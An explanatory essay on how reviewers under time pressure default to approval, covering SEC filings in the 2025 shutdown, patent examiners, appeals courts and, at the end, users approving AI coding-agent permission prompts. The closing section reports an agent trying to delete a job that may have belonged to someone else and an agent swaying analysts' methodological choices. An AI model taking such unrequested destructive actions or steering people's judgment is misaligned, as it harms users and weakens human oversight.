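Section 8(a) of the Securities Act makes a registration statement effective on the twentieth day after filing unless the SEC sets an earlier date or steps in. US merger notifications work in a similar way. The formal default for registration statements is therefore acceptance, but almost every company opts out of it. *SEC Shutdown*, a guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that companies put a standard sentence called the *delaying amendment* on the cover page. It postpones the effective date until the SEC has reviewed the filing and declared it effective, so an unread filing waits. This is the reverse of terms of service, where habit turns a formal default of refusal into acceptance.

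Companies have good reasons to give up the rule that favours them by making a filing effective automatically after 20 days. They normally set the price of a new share just before it starts trading, and the SEC's Rule 430A lets them leave the price out of the filing only if the SEC declares the filing effective. A company that relied on the automatic rule would have to name its price nearly three weeks ahead. Amending the filing without the SEC's consent also restarts the 20 days. The SEC can suspend a filing it finds misleading by issuing a stop order. A company is liable for misstatements whether or not the SEC reads them, so it gains something from having experienced reviewers look for them first. Davis Polk's *New SEC guidance facilitates IPOs during shutdown* (2025) calls the automatic route "little-used".

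### The 2025 shutdown

The US federal government shut down for 43 days from October 1, 2025. About 90% of the SEC's staff stopped work, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s ‘Make IPOs Great Again’ Plan Hits Shutdown Stumbling Block*. With nobody available to declare filings effective, a company could wait, or remove the delaying amendment and let its filing take effect automatically after 20 days. Before the shutdown, the SEC (2025) had reminded companies that they remained responsible for complete and accurate disclosure.

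On October 9 the SEC made the second option much easier. Its staff would not recommend action against companies that left out the pricing details, according to new guidance quoted in Morrison Foerster's *What to Know About the Effect of the U.S. Government Shutdown* (2025). MapLight, a Californian biotech company, had filed three days earlier and so had to state an exact price. It first sold shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), after the 20 days had passed, according to *IPO Prices After Registration Statement Effective Under 8(a)* (2025).

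Wang, Pinnamaneni and Bee (2025), in *Taking the Plunge*, searched the two main types of registration statement filed between October 1 and November 6 for the wording that triggers automatic effectiveness. They found 132 filings:

| Purpose of the filing | Number |
|---|---|
| Letting existing holders resell their shares | 51 |
| IPOs | 30 |
| IPOs of shell companies formed to buy another business | 20 |
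| New shares from companies already listed | 10 |
| Direct listings, which have no underwritten sale | 2 |
| Other | 19 |

The same search found only 23 for the 34-day shutdown of 2018–19, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of those took effect. Many companies restored the delaying amendment once the SEC reopened, according to *Government Shutdown Blues* (2025).

Even in 2025, the vast majority of companies kept the delaying amendment and stayed in the queue. The filings that passed without final clearance were disproportionately those that needed it least or had already been through much of the review. About 73% of these 132 filings were amendments to earlier ones, so many of the companies had probably already dealt with a first round of SEC comments. Wang and colleagues found that the IPOs that went ahead were mostly well advanced in the review, and that the SEC is less likely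 to review resales and new shares from listed companies.

More than 900 registration statements arrived at the SEC during the shutdown. *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown Guidance on Registration Statements* (Morrison, 2025) reproduces the agency's instructions of November 13. Companies that had removed the delaying amendment did not have to restore it, and staff would review the other filings in the order they had arrived. Earlier guidance had warned that staff might ask companies to restore the amendment. Goodwin's *Division of Corporation Finance Guidance on Operations After the Government Shutdown* (2025) notes that the new guidance dropped this warning. A filing made without the amendment on November 10 could therefore take effect at the end of the month, while staff were still reviewing filings from October.

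### What happened to the shares

Navan, a business travel company, held the best-known IPO of the shutdown. Its shares had fallen nearly 60% by the time CFO Dive (2026) reported that an investor had filed a proposed class action. The investor alleges that Navan knew on the day of the IPO that its sales and marketing costs had jumped 39% in a quarter, and that it failed to warn of this in its filing. No court had ruled on the allegations.

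Navan's fall is weak evidence of what the missing review would have caught. Its lawyers at Cooley say in *How Navan's IPO Stayed the Course* (2025) that they worked with the SEC's reviewers to clear outstanding comments before the shutdown. The disputed costs belonged to a quarter that ended on October 31, about when the shares began trading, so reviewers working from the filing would probably not have seen them. Shares of BillionToOne, another company that went public during the shutdown, surged on their debut, according to ION Analytics' *Mixed first trades test shutdown-era IPO confidence*. A fair test would compare later corrections and upheld lawsuits among the 132 filings with those among similar companies that waited for clearance, because share prices alone would not separate bad disclosure from bad luck.

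### Which annual reports the SEC reads

A listed company also has to publish an annual report, called a 10-K, and three quarterly ones. The SEC doesn't have to clear these reports. It can later send a *comment letter* asking the company to explain or correct something, but a report stands even if nobody at the SEC opens it.

Section 408 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the SEC to review every reporting company at least once every three years. It also lists factors for choosing companies to review more often: a material correction of past accounts, an unusually volatile share price, a very large market value, an unusual ratio of price to earnings at an emerging company, and importance to a whole sector of the economy. The staff add "elective" reviews according to risk. Radical Compliance's *Report Warns on SEC Disclosure Reviews*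 gives the example of concentrating on companies exposed to inflation one year and on those affected by a new accounting standard the next.

According to PwC's *The SEC Filing Review Process*, the SEC doesn't publish its full selection criteria, which makes it harder for a company to deliberately avoid review. Companies can still guess a good deal. A former SEC employee told Gunny and Hermis (2019), in *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities*, that reviewers generally look at large companies every year and small ones every three years. Some reviews cover the whole filing, some only the financial statements and key disclosures, and some a single topic.

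The three-year rule implies that the SEC must review about a third of companies a year on average. Outsiders can't easily tell how many it reviews, because a company without a comment letter may have had a clean review or no review. In Gunny and Hermis's sample of 26,620 annual reports from 2005 to 2013, 28% received a letter. The share reviewed must have been higher, since some reviews end without one.

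A required minimum level of review makes reviewers open files they would skip if they chose purely by risk. This takes time but lets them test their beliefs about which companies are safe.

### Reviewers in the busy season

More than 70% of the companies in Gunny and Hermis's sample ended their financial year in December, so most annual reports reach the SEC within a few weeks of one another. The researchers treated a December year-end as a sign that the reviewer was busy and compared those companies with the rest.

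In the raw figures, companies whose financial year ends in December received more comment letters, not fewer, because they tend to be larger and the SEC pays more attention to large companies. Gunny and Hermis therefore estimated two linked equations, one for the chance that the SEC reviews a report and one for the chance that a review leads to a letter, allowing for size, age, losses, debt, industry and other differences. After these adjustments, an average company's chance of a letter after a review was 1.56 percentage points lower in the busy season. This estimate is rough, because they converted their results into probabilities with the formula for a different type of model.

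The letters sent in the busy season were more serious. Gunny and Hermis's coefficients imply that these letters had about 26% higher odds of leading the company to correct its accounts, and about 12% higher odds of raising a problem with how it records revenue. They conclude that busy reviewers concentrate on the worst cases, as rational inattention predicts.

Simply dropping the trivial letters can't easily explain the first figure. If letters fell by 1.56 percentage points from an average of 28%, and all the missing letters were trivial, the serious share would rise by only about 6%. Busy reviewers may also look harder for serious errors, or December companies may have more of them in ways the equations miss. The estimate is also imprecise, and the true figure could be close to 6%.

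For false approvals, it matters more whether busy reviewers miss serious errors. Gunny and Hermis tested this by looking for later corrections that the SEC had not prompted in the 16,249 reports most likely to have been reviewed. Companies whose fiscal year ends in December did not have a significantly higher rate of these corrections. This is only partly reassuring, because the data leave out errors that nobody found.

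Reviewers also coped by taking longer. The first letter went out an average of 152 days after the report, and it came later in the busy season. Gunny and Hermis's main estimate of 47 extra days is for a company with a value of zero on every other measure, which no real company has. For a company of average size, adjusting for size alone lowers the estimate by about 30 days. Large companies got their letters sooner, and clients of the big audit firms waited longer, perhaps because reviewers trusted the auditors to have caught the worst problems.

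December filings arrive on schedule every year, and the SEC can spread the work over the following months. It can't defer the work this way when volume rises permanently, so an unexpected surge may be a better guide to the effects of a lasting rise. Matthew Ege, Jennifer Glenn and John Robinson (2020), in *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality*, studied periods when share offerings and mergers brought the SEC more urgent filings than usual, and found that its comment letters on periodic reports got worse.

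### A backlog with fewer reviewers

The SEC entered the 2025 shutdown short of staff. Its inspector general found in August that it had lost 27 of its 299 disclosure reviewers since February, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Staff Cuts Threaten Company Filing Reviews, Watchdog Says* (2025). The remaining reviewers were working with "inconsistent documentation and a lack of comprehensive guidance". Congress's audit agency, the GAO, later reported that departures in the fiscal year ending in September amounted to 14% of staff in the division that reviews filings and 18% across the SEC. The SEC's chairman, Atkins (2025), asked Congress for a 2026 budget with 447 fewer full-time posts.

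After the reopening, this smaller staff processed first-round comments on more than 600 filings between November 13 and March 19, up from just over 300 in the same months a year earlier. Much of the time came from other work. The SEC put routine reviews of public companies at the bottom of its priorities, according to PYMNTS's *SEC Staff ‘Working Expeditiously’ on Filings After Government Shutdown* (2025), and paused the annual programme under section 408. By late March 2026 it had restarted the programme but planned fewer reviews than in earlier years.

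The two defaults help to explain why the annual reports lost out. An unread registration statement with a delaying amendment holds up a sale, and the company waiting for the money complains. Dunshee, Hooper and Shah (2026), who expected first reviews to return to 27 to 30 days, advised companies in a hurry to call their examiner. A company has no reason to call about an unread annual report, because nothing is waiting on it. Under the three-year rule, a company last reviewed in early 2025 could go until 2028 without another review.

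The cost of this to investors is not yet clear. In March 2026 the SEC was about five months behind in publishing its comment letters, so a count of recent letters would fall even if the staff had sent as many as before.

### Investors and the annual report

Investors can make up for some of what the SEC doesn't read by reading it themselves. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, examined the server logs of EDGAR, the SEC's public database of filings. After they removed requests that looked automated, the average company's annual report was requested only 28.4 times immediately after filing.

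That number understates readership, because investors can also get reports from company websites and data services, and one download by a service may supply thousands of customers. A few readers can do much more good here than among software buyers. An investor who spots trouble in an annual report can sell shares, which lowers the price for everyone, including those who never opened the report.

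Reading a filing also pays far better. Suppose a new warning in a report lowers the value of a large company's shares by 1%. A fund that can sell $20 million of them before others notice avoids a $200,000 loss, which easily covers a few days of an analyst's time. If the company is so small that the fund holds only $100,000 of its shares, the same discovery saves $1,000 and may not be worth the effort. Investors therefore have the least reason to read small companies' reports, which the SEC also reviews least often.

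Share prices seem to reflect the text of filings slowly, even at large companies. In *Lazy Prices*, Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen (2020) compared each quarterly and annual report that American companies filed from 1995 to 2014 with the same company's earlier one. Companies tend to reuse last year's wording, so a large change suggests that something has happened. The researchers calculated the return from buying shares in companies whose text had changed little and betting against those whose text had changed a lot. In its most profitable version, this strategy earned 1.88% a month more than standard measures of risk would explain, or over 22% a year. Changes to the text also predicted bankruptcies and lower profits.

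Share prices hardly reacted when the altered reports came out, and the losses followed over later months. This suggests that investors overlooked the changes, since prices would normally have moved at least a little on the day if investors had noticed the changes but underestimated their importance. The 22% is the best of several results, and trading and short-selling costs would reduce a real investor's return.

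### Whether machines have closed the gap

A computer can compare two annual reports in seconds, so this task now takes far less human attention. Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang (2023) estimated in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* that machines already made more than three-quarters of EDGAR downloads in 2016.

Economic theory suggests that the gap will shrink but not close. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that if prices already reflected everything in public documents, nobody would earn anything by studying them, and people would stop. Some mispricing therefore has to remain to pay for the reading, but less is needed as reading gets cheaper. Publishing a pattern also seems to shrink it. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) followed 97 patterns that had predicted share returns and found that the returns were 58% lower after academics published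 them. If *Lazy Prices* went the same way, its best result would fall from 22% a year to about 9%.

The study's data end in 2014, before language models could summarise a report or explain why a paragraph had changed. Repeating the study on filings from the past three years would show whether prices now move on the day an altered report appears. The new study would have to separate comparing the reports, which took little computing long before language models, from judging which changes matter, because a program that flags every altered sentence can leave an analyst with more to check.

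Companies have also adapted their wording to automated readers. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that signal bad news in financial documents, and it came to be used in many automated readers. Cao and colleagues found that companies with many machine readers then cut their use of those words, compared with similar words on a general-purpose list. This made their reports look more positive on the machines' measure, whether or not their businesses had improved.

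## Patent examiners and appeal judges with less time per case

The SEC's busy season is a rough test of how workload affects reviews, because the companies that file then also tend to be larger. US patent examiners and appeal judges provide a cleaner test. Examiners get fewer hours per application each time they are promoted, regardless of which applications they have. Two federal appeals courts received thousands of extra immigration cases after 2002 because the Justice Department changed its procedures. Researchers could therefore compare decisions by the same examiner or court before and after the time per case fell.

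### Granting a patent takes less work than refusing one

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited period. American law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so the default is acceptance. An examiner must grant the patent unless they can give a valid reason to refuse it.

Most of the work is comparing the application's *claims*, the statements that define what the patent would cover, with the *prior art*, earlier patents and publications. The applicant lists some prior art, and the examiner searches for more. An invention isn't new if a single earlier document covers it. Showing that an invention is *obvious* takes longer, because the examiner usually has to find several documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. The examiner then writes to the applicant, who can change the claims or argue back before the examiner decides.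 The whole process takes an examiner about 19 hours on average.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, collected the 1.4 million applications that the US Patent Office received from March 2001 and decided by July 2012. Examiners objected to 72% of them as obvious, at least in part, and granted 68%. At least 39% of applications must therefore have drawn that objection and still become patents, often after the applicant changed the claims, so examiners clearly do more than approve applications by default.

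The accept-or-refuse model assumes that learning about a proposal takes effort but that accepting or refusing it does not. At the Patent Office, refusing takes more work than granting, because a refusal needs written reasons that can survive the applicant's reply, while a grant needs almost no justification. An examiner who strongly suspects that an invention is obvious, but runs out of hours before proving it, is supposed to grant the patent. Time pressure can therefore lead to more grants even when it doesn't change what the examiner believes.

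A refusal is also less final than a grant, because an applicant who receives a final rejection can restart the process by filing again for the same invention.

### The same examiner with fewer hours

The Patent Office sets an examiner's hours per application according to the technical field and the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale. Each promotion cuts the allowance by 10 to 15%, and examiners are expected to meet quotas every two weeks. An examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours for an application in artificial intelligence and 19.7 for one in compound tools, one of the simplest fields. At GS-14, the allowances are 23.4 and 10.2 hours. The office had barely changed these allowances since 1976, apart from adding two hours per application in 2010.

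Cutting the hours makes sense if experienced examiners work enough faster to make up for the lost time. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman matched the applications with staff records for about 9,000 examiners and compared each examiner's decisions across grades. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so a promotion shouldn't bring an examiner better inventions.

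| Grade | Hours per application (compound tools) | Grant rate compared with GS-7 | The same, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | +3.8 points | +2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

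The grant rate rose at every step, and was 10 to 19 percentage points higher by the time an examiner's hours per case had roughly halved. It also rose by 10.4 points in a smaller sample that followed only examiners who climbed from GS-7 to GS-14, so the result doesn't depend on comparing examiners who were promoted quickly with those who weren't.

### Experience, pay and supervision

Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat found in 2012 that examiners with more years at the office granted more patents. They studied 10,000 applications from a single month and had no record of promotions, so they couldn't separate the effect of experience from the cut in hours at each promotion. Frakes and Wasserman could separate the two, and found that the grant rate jumps at each promotion and eventually drifts down while the examiner stays at the new grade. After examiners had spent nine or more years at GS-14, their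 grant rate was more than five percentage points lower than in their first years at that grade.

Neither higher pay nor growing leniency can easily explain this, because examiners' grant rates fall within a grade even as they keep getting raises. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to build a case for refusal in the time they have, until the next promotion reduces that time.

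The kinds of objection examiners raised also changed. Between GS-7 and GS-14, obviousness fell by five points as a share of all objections, from an average of about 45%, while the other kinds levelled off. Examiners also seem to have searched less. They found 55% of the prior art listed on the average granted patent, but their share was five points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. This finding is less certain than the first, because the drop shrinks to two points after allowing for experience.

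Frakes and Wasserman also checked whether the applicant had already filed in Europe or Japan and whether it was a large organisation, which examiners can't influence. Neither feature changed much as examiners were promoted. If promoted examiners had received stronger applications, at least one of these features probably would have changed more.

Supervision is harder to rule out. Examiners start to sign off some of their own decisions partway through GS-13, and all of them at GS-14. Grants had already risen at earlier promotions, when the formal rules on supervision stayed the same, but supervisors may have checked less. In that case extra hours would be the wrong remedy. Frakes and Wasserman reply that an examiner who was slacking would have no special reason to drop obviousness objections, but this isn't a strong reply, because someone avoiding effort would drop the most laborious objections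 first. The pattern within grades is better evidence against lax supervision, because supervisors would have had to relax at each promotion and then slowly tighten up again to produce it.

### The extra patents were weaker

An examiner who grants more patents may simply be refusing fewer good applications. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman checked 172,103 US patents whose owners had also applied to the European Patent Office and the Japan Patent Office, which have similar standards and spend more on each application. Of these inventions, 44% were allowed by both foreign offices. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to succeed at both than patents granted by GS-7 examiners.

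A rough calculation shows how weak the additional patents must have been. If the grant rate rises from 60% to 70% with promotion, and the share of patents that also succeed abroad falls from 50% to 43%, then 100 applications produce about 30 patents that succeed abroad both before and after the promotion. The ten additional patents would have added almost no successes. With the larger estimate of the rise in grants, from about 54% to 73%, around a quarter of the additional patents would have succeeded abroad, half the rate of the others.

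This calculation assumes that grants rose equally for inventions with and without foreign applications. A foreign refusal doesn't prove that a US patent is invalid, and an applicant may abandon a foreign application for business reasons. But such errors could produce the pattern on their own only if they differed by the examiner's grade.

The additional grants nearly meet the definition of false approvals, since the same examiner would have refused them with more time. According to Frakes and Wasserman, giving every examiner as much time per case as a GS-7 examiner gets would lower the office's grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. Some of those refusals would be mistakes, but the foreign results suggest that most would not. The 14-point estimate depends on old data and, at the lower grades, on examiners who waited unusually long for promotion.

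### Lemley's case for light examination

Even 40,000 weak patents a year might not justify more examination. Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, argued that very few patents are ever licensed or taken to court. Most go unused, or serve an uncontroversial purpose such as helping a company raise money. He thought society would do better to let courts closely examine the few patents that matter than to pay for longer examination of all of them. The Patent Office would then be "rationally ignorant" of whether many of its patents are valid.

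The argument is that a patent office can rationally examine applications less closely because disputed patents will be examined again later. Suppose a more careful examination costs an extra $2,000 per application and one application in 50 leads to a dispute. The office would spend an extra $100,000 for each dispute. This is worthwhile only if it avoids, on average, more than $100,000 in legal fees and other harm per dispute, counting the disputes it doesn't prevent.

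Lemley had to guess some of the numbers in his calculation. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced the guesses with estimates from their data and reached the opposite conclusion. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, Frakes and Wasserman put the cost of doubling examination time at $660 million a year, and the savings in application and litigation costs at more than $900 million. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019), they expected the grant rate to fall by 19 points, which would mean 2,436 fewer instances of a patent appearing in a lawsuit and save about $572 million.

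The litigation savings alone would therefore not pay for the extra hours. The benefits exceed the cost only when they include the roughly $330 million that applicants would save on their dealings with the office. If doubling examination time prevented only half as much litigation as Frakes and Wasserman estimate, total savings would drop to roughly $615 million, below the cost. However, the comparison leaves out what may be the largest harm from invalid patents, that they raise prices and discourage companies from building on ideas that should have been free to use. Counting this harm would strengthen the case for more time, but it is much harder to measure than legal fees.

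Lemley's argument also depends on courts seeing the patents that matter. Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges doubted that they do, in a 2004 passage that IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004) reproduces. They argued that a patent's owner often has much more to gain from a lawsuit than a challenger does, because a company that gets a bad patent struck down pays its own lawyers while all its competitors benefit for free. If the owner asks for $50,000 and a trial would cost $1 million, most companies will pay. Such a patent does damage without reaching a judge, and anyone counting lawsuits would class it as unimportant.

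Duffy (2019) raises a different objection, from administrative law, which expects agencies to give reasons for their decisions. An office that knowingly stays ignorant can't have reasons for thinking that each patent meets the legal standard. The United States took this to the extreme from 1793 to 1836, when it registered patents without examining whether the inventions were new.

Frakes and Wasserman's figures support more examination, though not by a wide margin if one counts only easily measured savings. Lemley's reasoning would still apply once further hours cost more than they save.

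### The queue and AI search

With a fixed budget, doubling the hours spent on each application would halve the number the office decides and lengthen the queue. Frakes and Wasserman cite an estimate that one more year of waiting could cost the world economy nearly $12 billion. Managers may also favour speed because it is easier to measure than quality. In 2008 the office called reducing delays and the backlog its biggest challenge. In 2015 a government inspector found its checks on the quality of examiners' decisions largely ineffective.

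The queue has since grown so large that longer examinations would be hard to introduce. More than 800,000 applications were waiting for an examiner's first look in early 2025. In October 2025 the Patent Office announced a pilot programme in which AI software searches the prior art before an examiner opens the file. The applicant receives a ranked list of up to ten documents and can then narrow the claims or withdraw.

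The pilot makes searching faster, and searching is one of the tasks examiners appear to cut when they are short of time. It helps less with explaining why someone would have combined two documents, the task where Frakes and Wasserman found the clearest decline. Its effect on bad patents will also depend on how the office uses the time saved. If managers shorten the allowance per application to reduce the queue, examiners could have better search results but no more time to use them. Repeating the promotion study on applications from the past few years would show whether examiners with these tools still grant more patents when they get fewer hours per application.

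In a proposal for the Hamilton Project, a policy group, Frakes and Wasserman also recommend changes that don't depend on faster searching. They would limit repeat applications for the same invention, which would make refusals more final. They would also change the office's fees, because the current structure gives it a financial reason to grant patents when its income falls short of its costs.

### One-member decisions at the immigration appeals board

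In Lemley's proposal, courts deal with some of the errors that a busy agency lets through. The US immigration system did something similar in 2002 without planning to. The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, reviews the decisions of immigration judges, including orders to deport people. In February 2002 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, promised to clear a backlog of some 56,000 cases. The next month, the board's chair extended a "streamlined" procedure to all asylum and deportation appeals (Huang 2011, *Lightened Scrutiny*). One member would now normally decide a case instead of three, and could uphold the immigration judge's decision without writing an opinion. The board had already changed its procedures in 1999 to deal with backlogs (Baum 2010).

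Streamlining was a triage rule that gave nearly every appeal a lighter examination and made upholding a deportation order a board member's quickest option. The board doubled its output almost immediately. More of its decisions upheld deportation than before, and over half were summary orders with no explanation.

The rule shifted work from the board to the federal appeals courts. People who lost at the board could still ask those courts to review the decision, and a much larger share of them now did. The courts had no say in the change, and nobody at the agency seems to have expected this result. A staff lawyer at one of the courts described offices so full of briefs that only narrow paths led to the desks.

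Federal law sends these appeals to the court for the region where the immigration judge heard the case. About three-quarters of them went to the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. The caseload of each rose by more than 40%, while caseloads in the other circuits rose much less.

### Fewer reversals in unrelated cases

These courts also hear civil appeals, in which someone who lost in a federal district court asks the appeals court to overturn the ruling. The appeals court is the approver, and the ruling stands unless the court reverses it.

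Some judges had long suspected that heavy caseloads made them more willing to let rulings stand. Richard Posner, an appeal judge and legal scholar, suggested this in the 1990s, though he wrote in 2006 that he had no impression that quality had fallen. Reversal rates had been declining for decades as caseloads grew. But the mix of cases had also changed. Prisoners, for instance, were bringing many more appeals. A rise in weak appeals would lower the reversal rate even if judges reviewed every case thoroughly.

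Huang used the immigration surge to get around this problem. He looked only at civil appeals, such as disputes over contracts, injuries and civil rights. He left out prisoners' suits and criminal cases because the law on both had changed. Immigration appeals go directly from the board to the appeals courts, so they couldn't have overloaded the district judges whose rulings he was studying. Any effect on civil cases would have to come from crowding at the appeals court. The other nine numbered circuits, which the surge hardly affected, showed what might have happened without it.

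Three years into the surge, the share of civil appeals ending in a reversal was about four percentage points lower in each of the two affected circuits than it would otherwise have been. Before the surge, the Second Circuit reversed about 10% of civil appeals and the Ninth about 13%, counting any case where the court undid at least part of the ruling or sent it back. If the estimate is right, roughly four in ten appellants who would previously have won something in the Second Circuit got nothing, as did three in ten in the Ninth. Reversal rates in the other circuits stayed flat.

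Judges on the Second Circuit had also been short of time earlier. By spring 1998, five of the court's thirteen judgeships were vacant because the Senate had held up nominations, and the chief judge declared an emergency. Reversals fell as the seats emptied and recovered after the Senate filled four of them later that year.

### Rival explanations for the drop

The 1998 episode makes it unlikely that reversals changed because judges appointed by different presidents view appeals differently. Four of the five departing judges were Republican appointees, and President Clinton chose all the replacements, so the court became more Democratic both when the seats emptied and when they filled. Reversals, however, fell and then rose. A change in legal doctrine could explain this only if it had turned around just as abruptly.

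The disruption in New York after the attacks of September 11, 2001 is unlikely to explain the fall in reversals. Its effect should have been greatest at the end of that year and then faded, but reversals kept falling as the surge went on, and they fell in the Ninth Circuit too.

Weaker civil cases could also have caused the drop, although the number of civil appeals did not change suddenly in either circuit. The drop remains when Huang excludes cases involving people without lawyers, and also when he excludes cases involving the federal government, some of whose lawyers had moved to immigration work.

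Only two courts received the extra cases, so anything else that affected just those two would look like an effect of caseload. The estimated size of the drop also depends on how reversal rates would have changed without the extra cases. They had been rising in the two circuits, partly because the Second Circuit was recovering from its vacancies. Huang's main estimate assumes that the rise would have stopped anyway, and assuming that it would have continued makes the effect larger.

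Huang also couldn't see how the change came about, since his data cover whole courts and don't identify judges. Staff lawyers may have handled more of the work, or judges may have heard fewer oral arguments. Busy courts may also have put off their hardest cases, which would mean that some reversals were only delayed. Huang therefore grouped appeals by the date they began as well as the date they ended, and the drop appears both ways. This weakens the delay explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the slowest of the later appeals may not have finished when the data end in 2005.

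### Whether the judges were wrong to defer

Reversing a ruling usually takes longer than upholding it. Ruggero Aldisert, an appeal judge, warned in 1997 that courts would uphold some rulings because reversing them would require a researched opinion that takes time to write. Patent examiners can likewise justify granting an application more quickly than rejecting it.

Deferring to trial judges may still have been sensible. An appeal judge may know no more law than the trial judge, who saw the witnesses. The appeal judge's main advantage is having more time to think, but that advantage shrinks when cases pile up. Huang argues that forcing an overloaded court to reverse as often as before could introduce new errors. An extra ruling left standing would count as a false approval if the judges would have reversed it after full study, even if deferring was the best they could do in the time they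 had.

The people who lost these appeals had no way of knowing that their chances had worsened, because the official standards for reviewing a ruling were largely unchanged and the crowded court's decisions read much like those of a court with more time. The number of civil appeals didn't drop, which suggests that few lawyers noticed the change. Huang calls the resulting differences between regions "silent splits". The Supreme Court can't easily correct them, because it hears about 80 of the roughly 60,000 federal appeals a year and looks mainly for cases where courts have stated the law differently.

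Huang recommends quickly matching the number of judges to the caseload in each region. When he wrote, Congress had created no new appeal judgeships since 1990, while the number of appeals had grown by nearly half. The Second Circuit adopted its own triage rule in October 2005, when it began deciding most asylum and deportation appeals without oral argument to leave more time for other cases. Immigration cases still took up 30 to 40% of its docket each year, according to an undated statement by the New York County Lawyers' Association.

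### Errors that nobody appeals

Appeal courts can correct only the decisions that someone appeals. Fragomen's *New Study Reveals Surprising Data on Certain Immigration Appeals*, a law firm's summary of research by David Hausman, reports that some immigration judges order deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues. The appeals board and the courts don't overturn these harsher judges more often. According to Hausman, this is because the cases that reach them aren't representative of the cases the harsher judges decide.

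This makes a low reversal rate weaker evidence about the quality of the original decisions. It also weakens any plan, such as Lemley's proposal, that relies on later review to make up for a light first examination. An overcharged licensee may pay a small fee to avoid a lawsuit, and someone facing deportation may have no lawyer to file an appeal. In both cases the error remains because contesting it costs too much for the person it hurts.

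The Justice Department changed the immigration board's appeal procedures again with an interim rule of February 6, 2026. The Center for Gender & Refugee Studies' *CGRS Comment on BIA Appellate Procedures IFR* (2026) opposed the rule in April as unlawful and contrary to the country's international obligations. If the new procedures send another wave of cases to the federal courts, those cases will again fall mostly on the regions where immigration judges decide the most cases. Researchers could look for a spillover in the reversal rates for civil appeals in those regions' federal courts.

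## Permission prompts from AI coding agents

Patent examiners have hours for each application, but a programmer supervising an AI coding agent may face dozens or hundreds of proposals in a working day. Most are a single line long, and the programmer can approve or reject each with a keystroke. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published figures on how its users answer these requests and has tested how people respond when a request is dangerous.

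### How an agent asks

A coding agent uses a language model, software that generates text and code, to carry out programming tasks that the user describes in ordinary words. The agent reads and edits the project's files and runs commands on the user's computer to test the result, install other software or send data over the network. These commands can generally do whatever they would do if the user typed them, including deleting files or changing a live database.

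In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. It can read files in the project folder without asking. The user can allow an action, refuse it, or tell Claude Code not to ask again about that kind of action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that two other coding agents, Codex and Copilot CLI, also distinguish one-off approval from permission that lasts for a session or longer.

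The formal default is refusal, because a command doesn't run unless someone approves it. But the agent stops working until it gets an answer, so ignoring a prompt delays the user's work. Inc. Russia reports that in Anthropic's study of its own staff, agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person to reply. Much of that waiting probably had nothing to do with permissions, but waiting gives users a reason to answer quickly.

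### Commands and plans

Users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. By August the figure had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users may have been reading less, the agent may have been proposing fewer bad commands, or the mix of users and prompts may have changed.

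The same users reject 39% of plans, a much higher rate than for individual commands. A plan is a written outline of what the agent intends to do before it changes anything. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

The difference in stakes could produce this gap even if users don't approve by reflex. A bad plan can waste an hour of work, while most commands are small steps that the user can undo. In the accept-or-refuse model, users stop reading small proposals first when attention becomes scarce. A plan is also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information. Requests to run a command, which make up most prompts, usually show only the command on a single line. The user therefore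 learns more from a minute spent on a plan than from a minute spent on commands.

The agent may also propose more bad plans than bad commands. Users often reject a plan only to ask for changes, and they lose little by doing so because the agent hasn't started the work. By the time a command appears, the user may have approved the plan behind it and have less to object to.

Approving plans instead of commands would not necessarily help users catch dangerous steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked the agent to cancel a job. The agent looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. A plan to "find the job and cancel it" would have looked fine to the user.

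A few large proposals also give the agent more influence over each decision. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a statistical analysis. For each of four decisions about method, the researchers told the agent to favour one of two reasonable options, chosen at random. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them.

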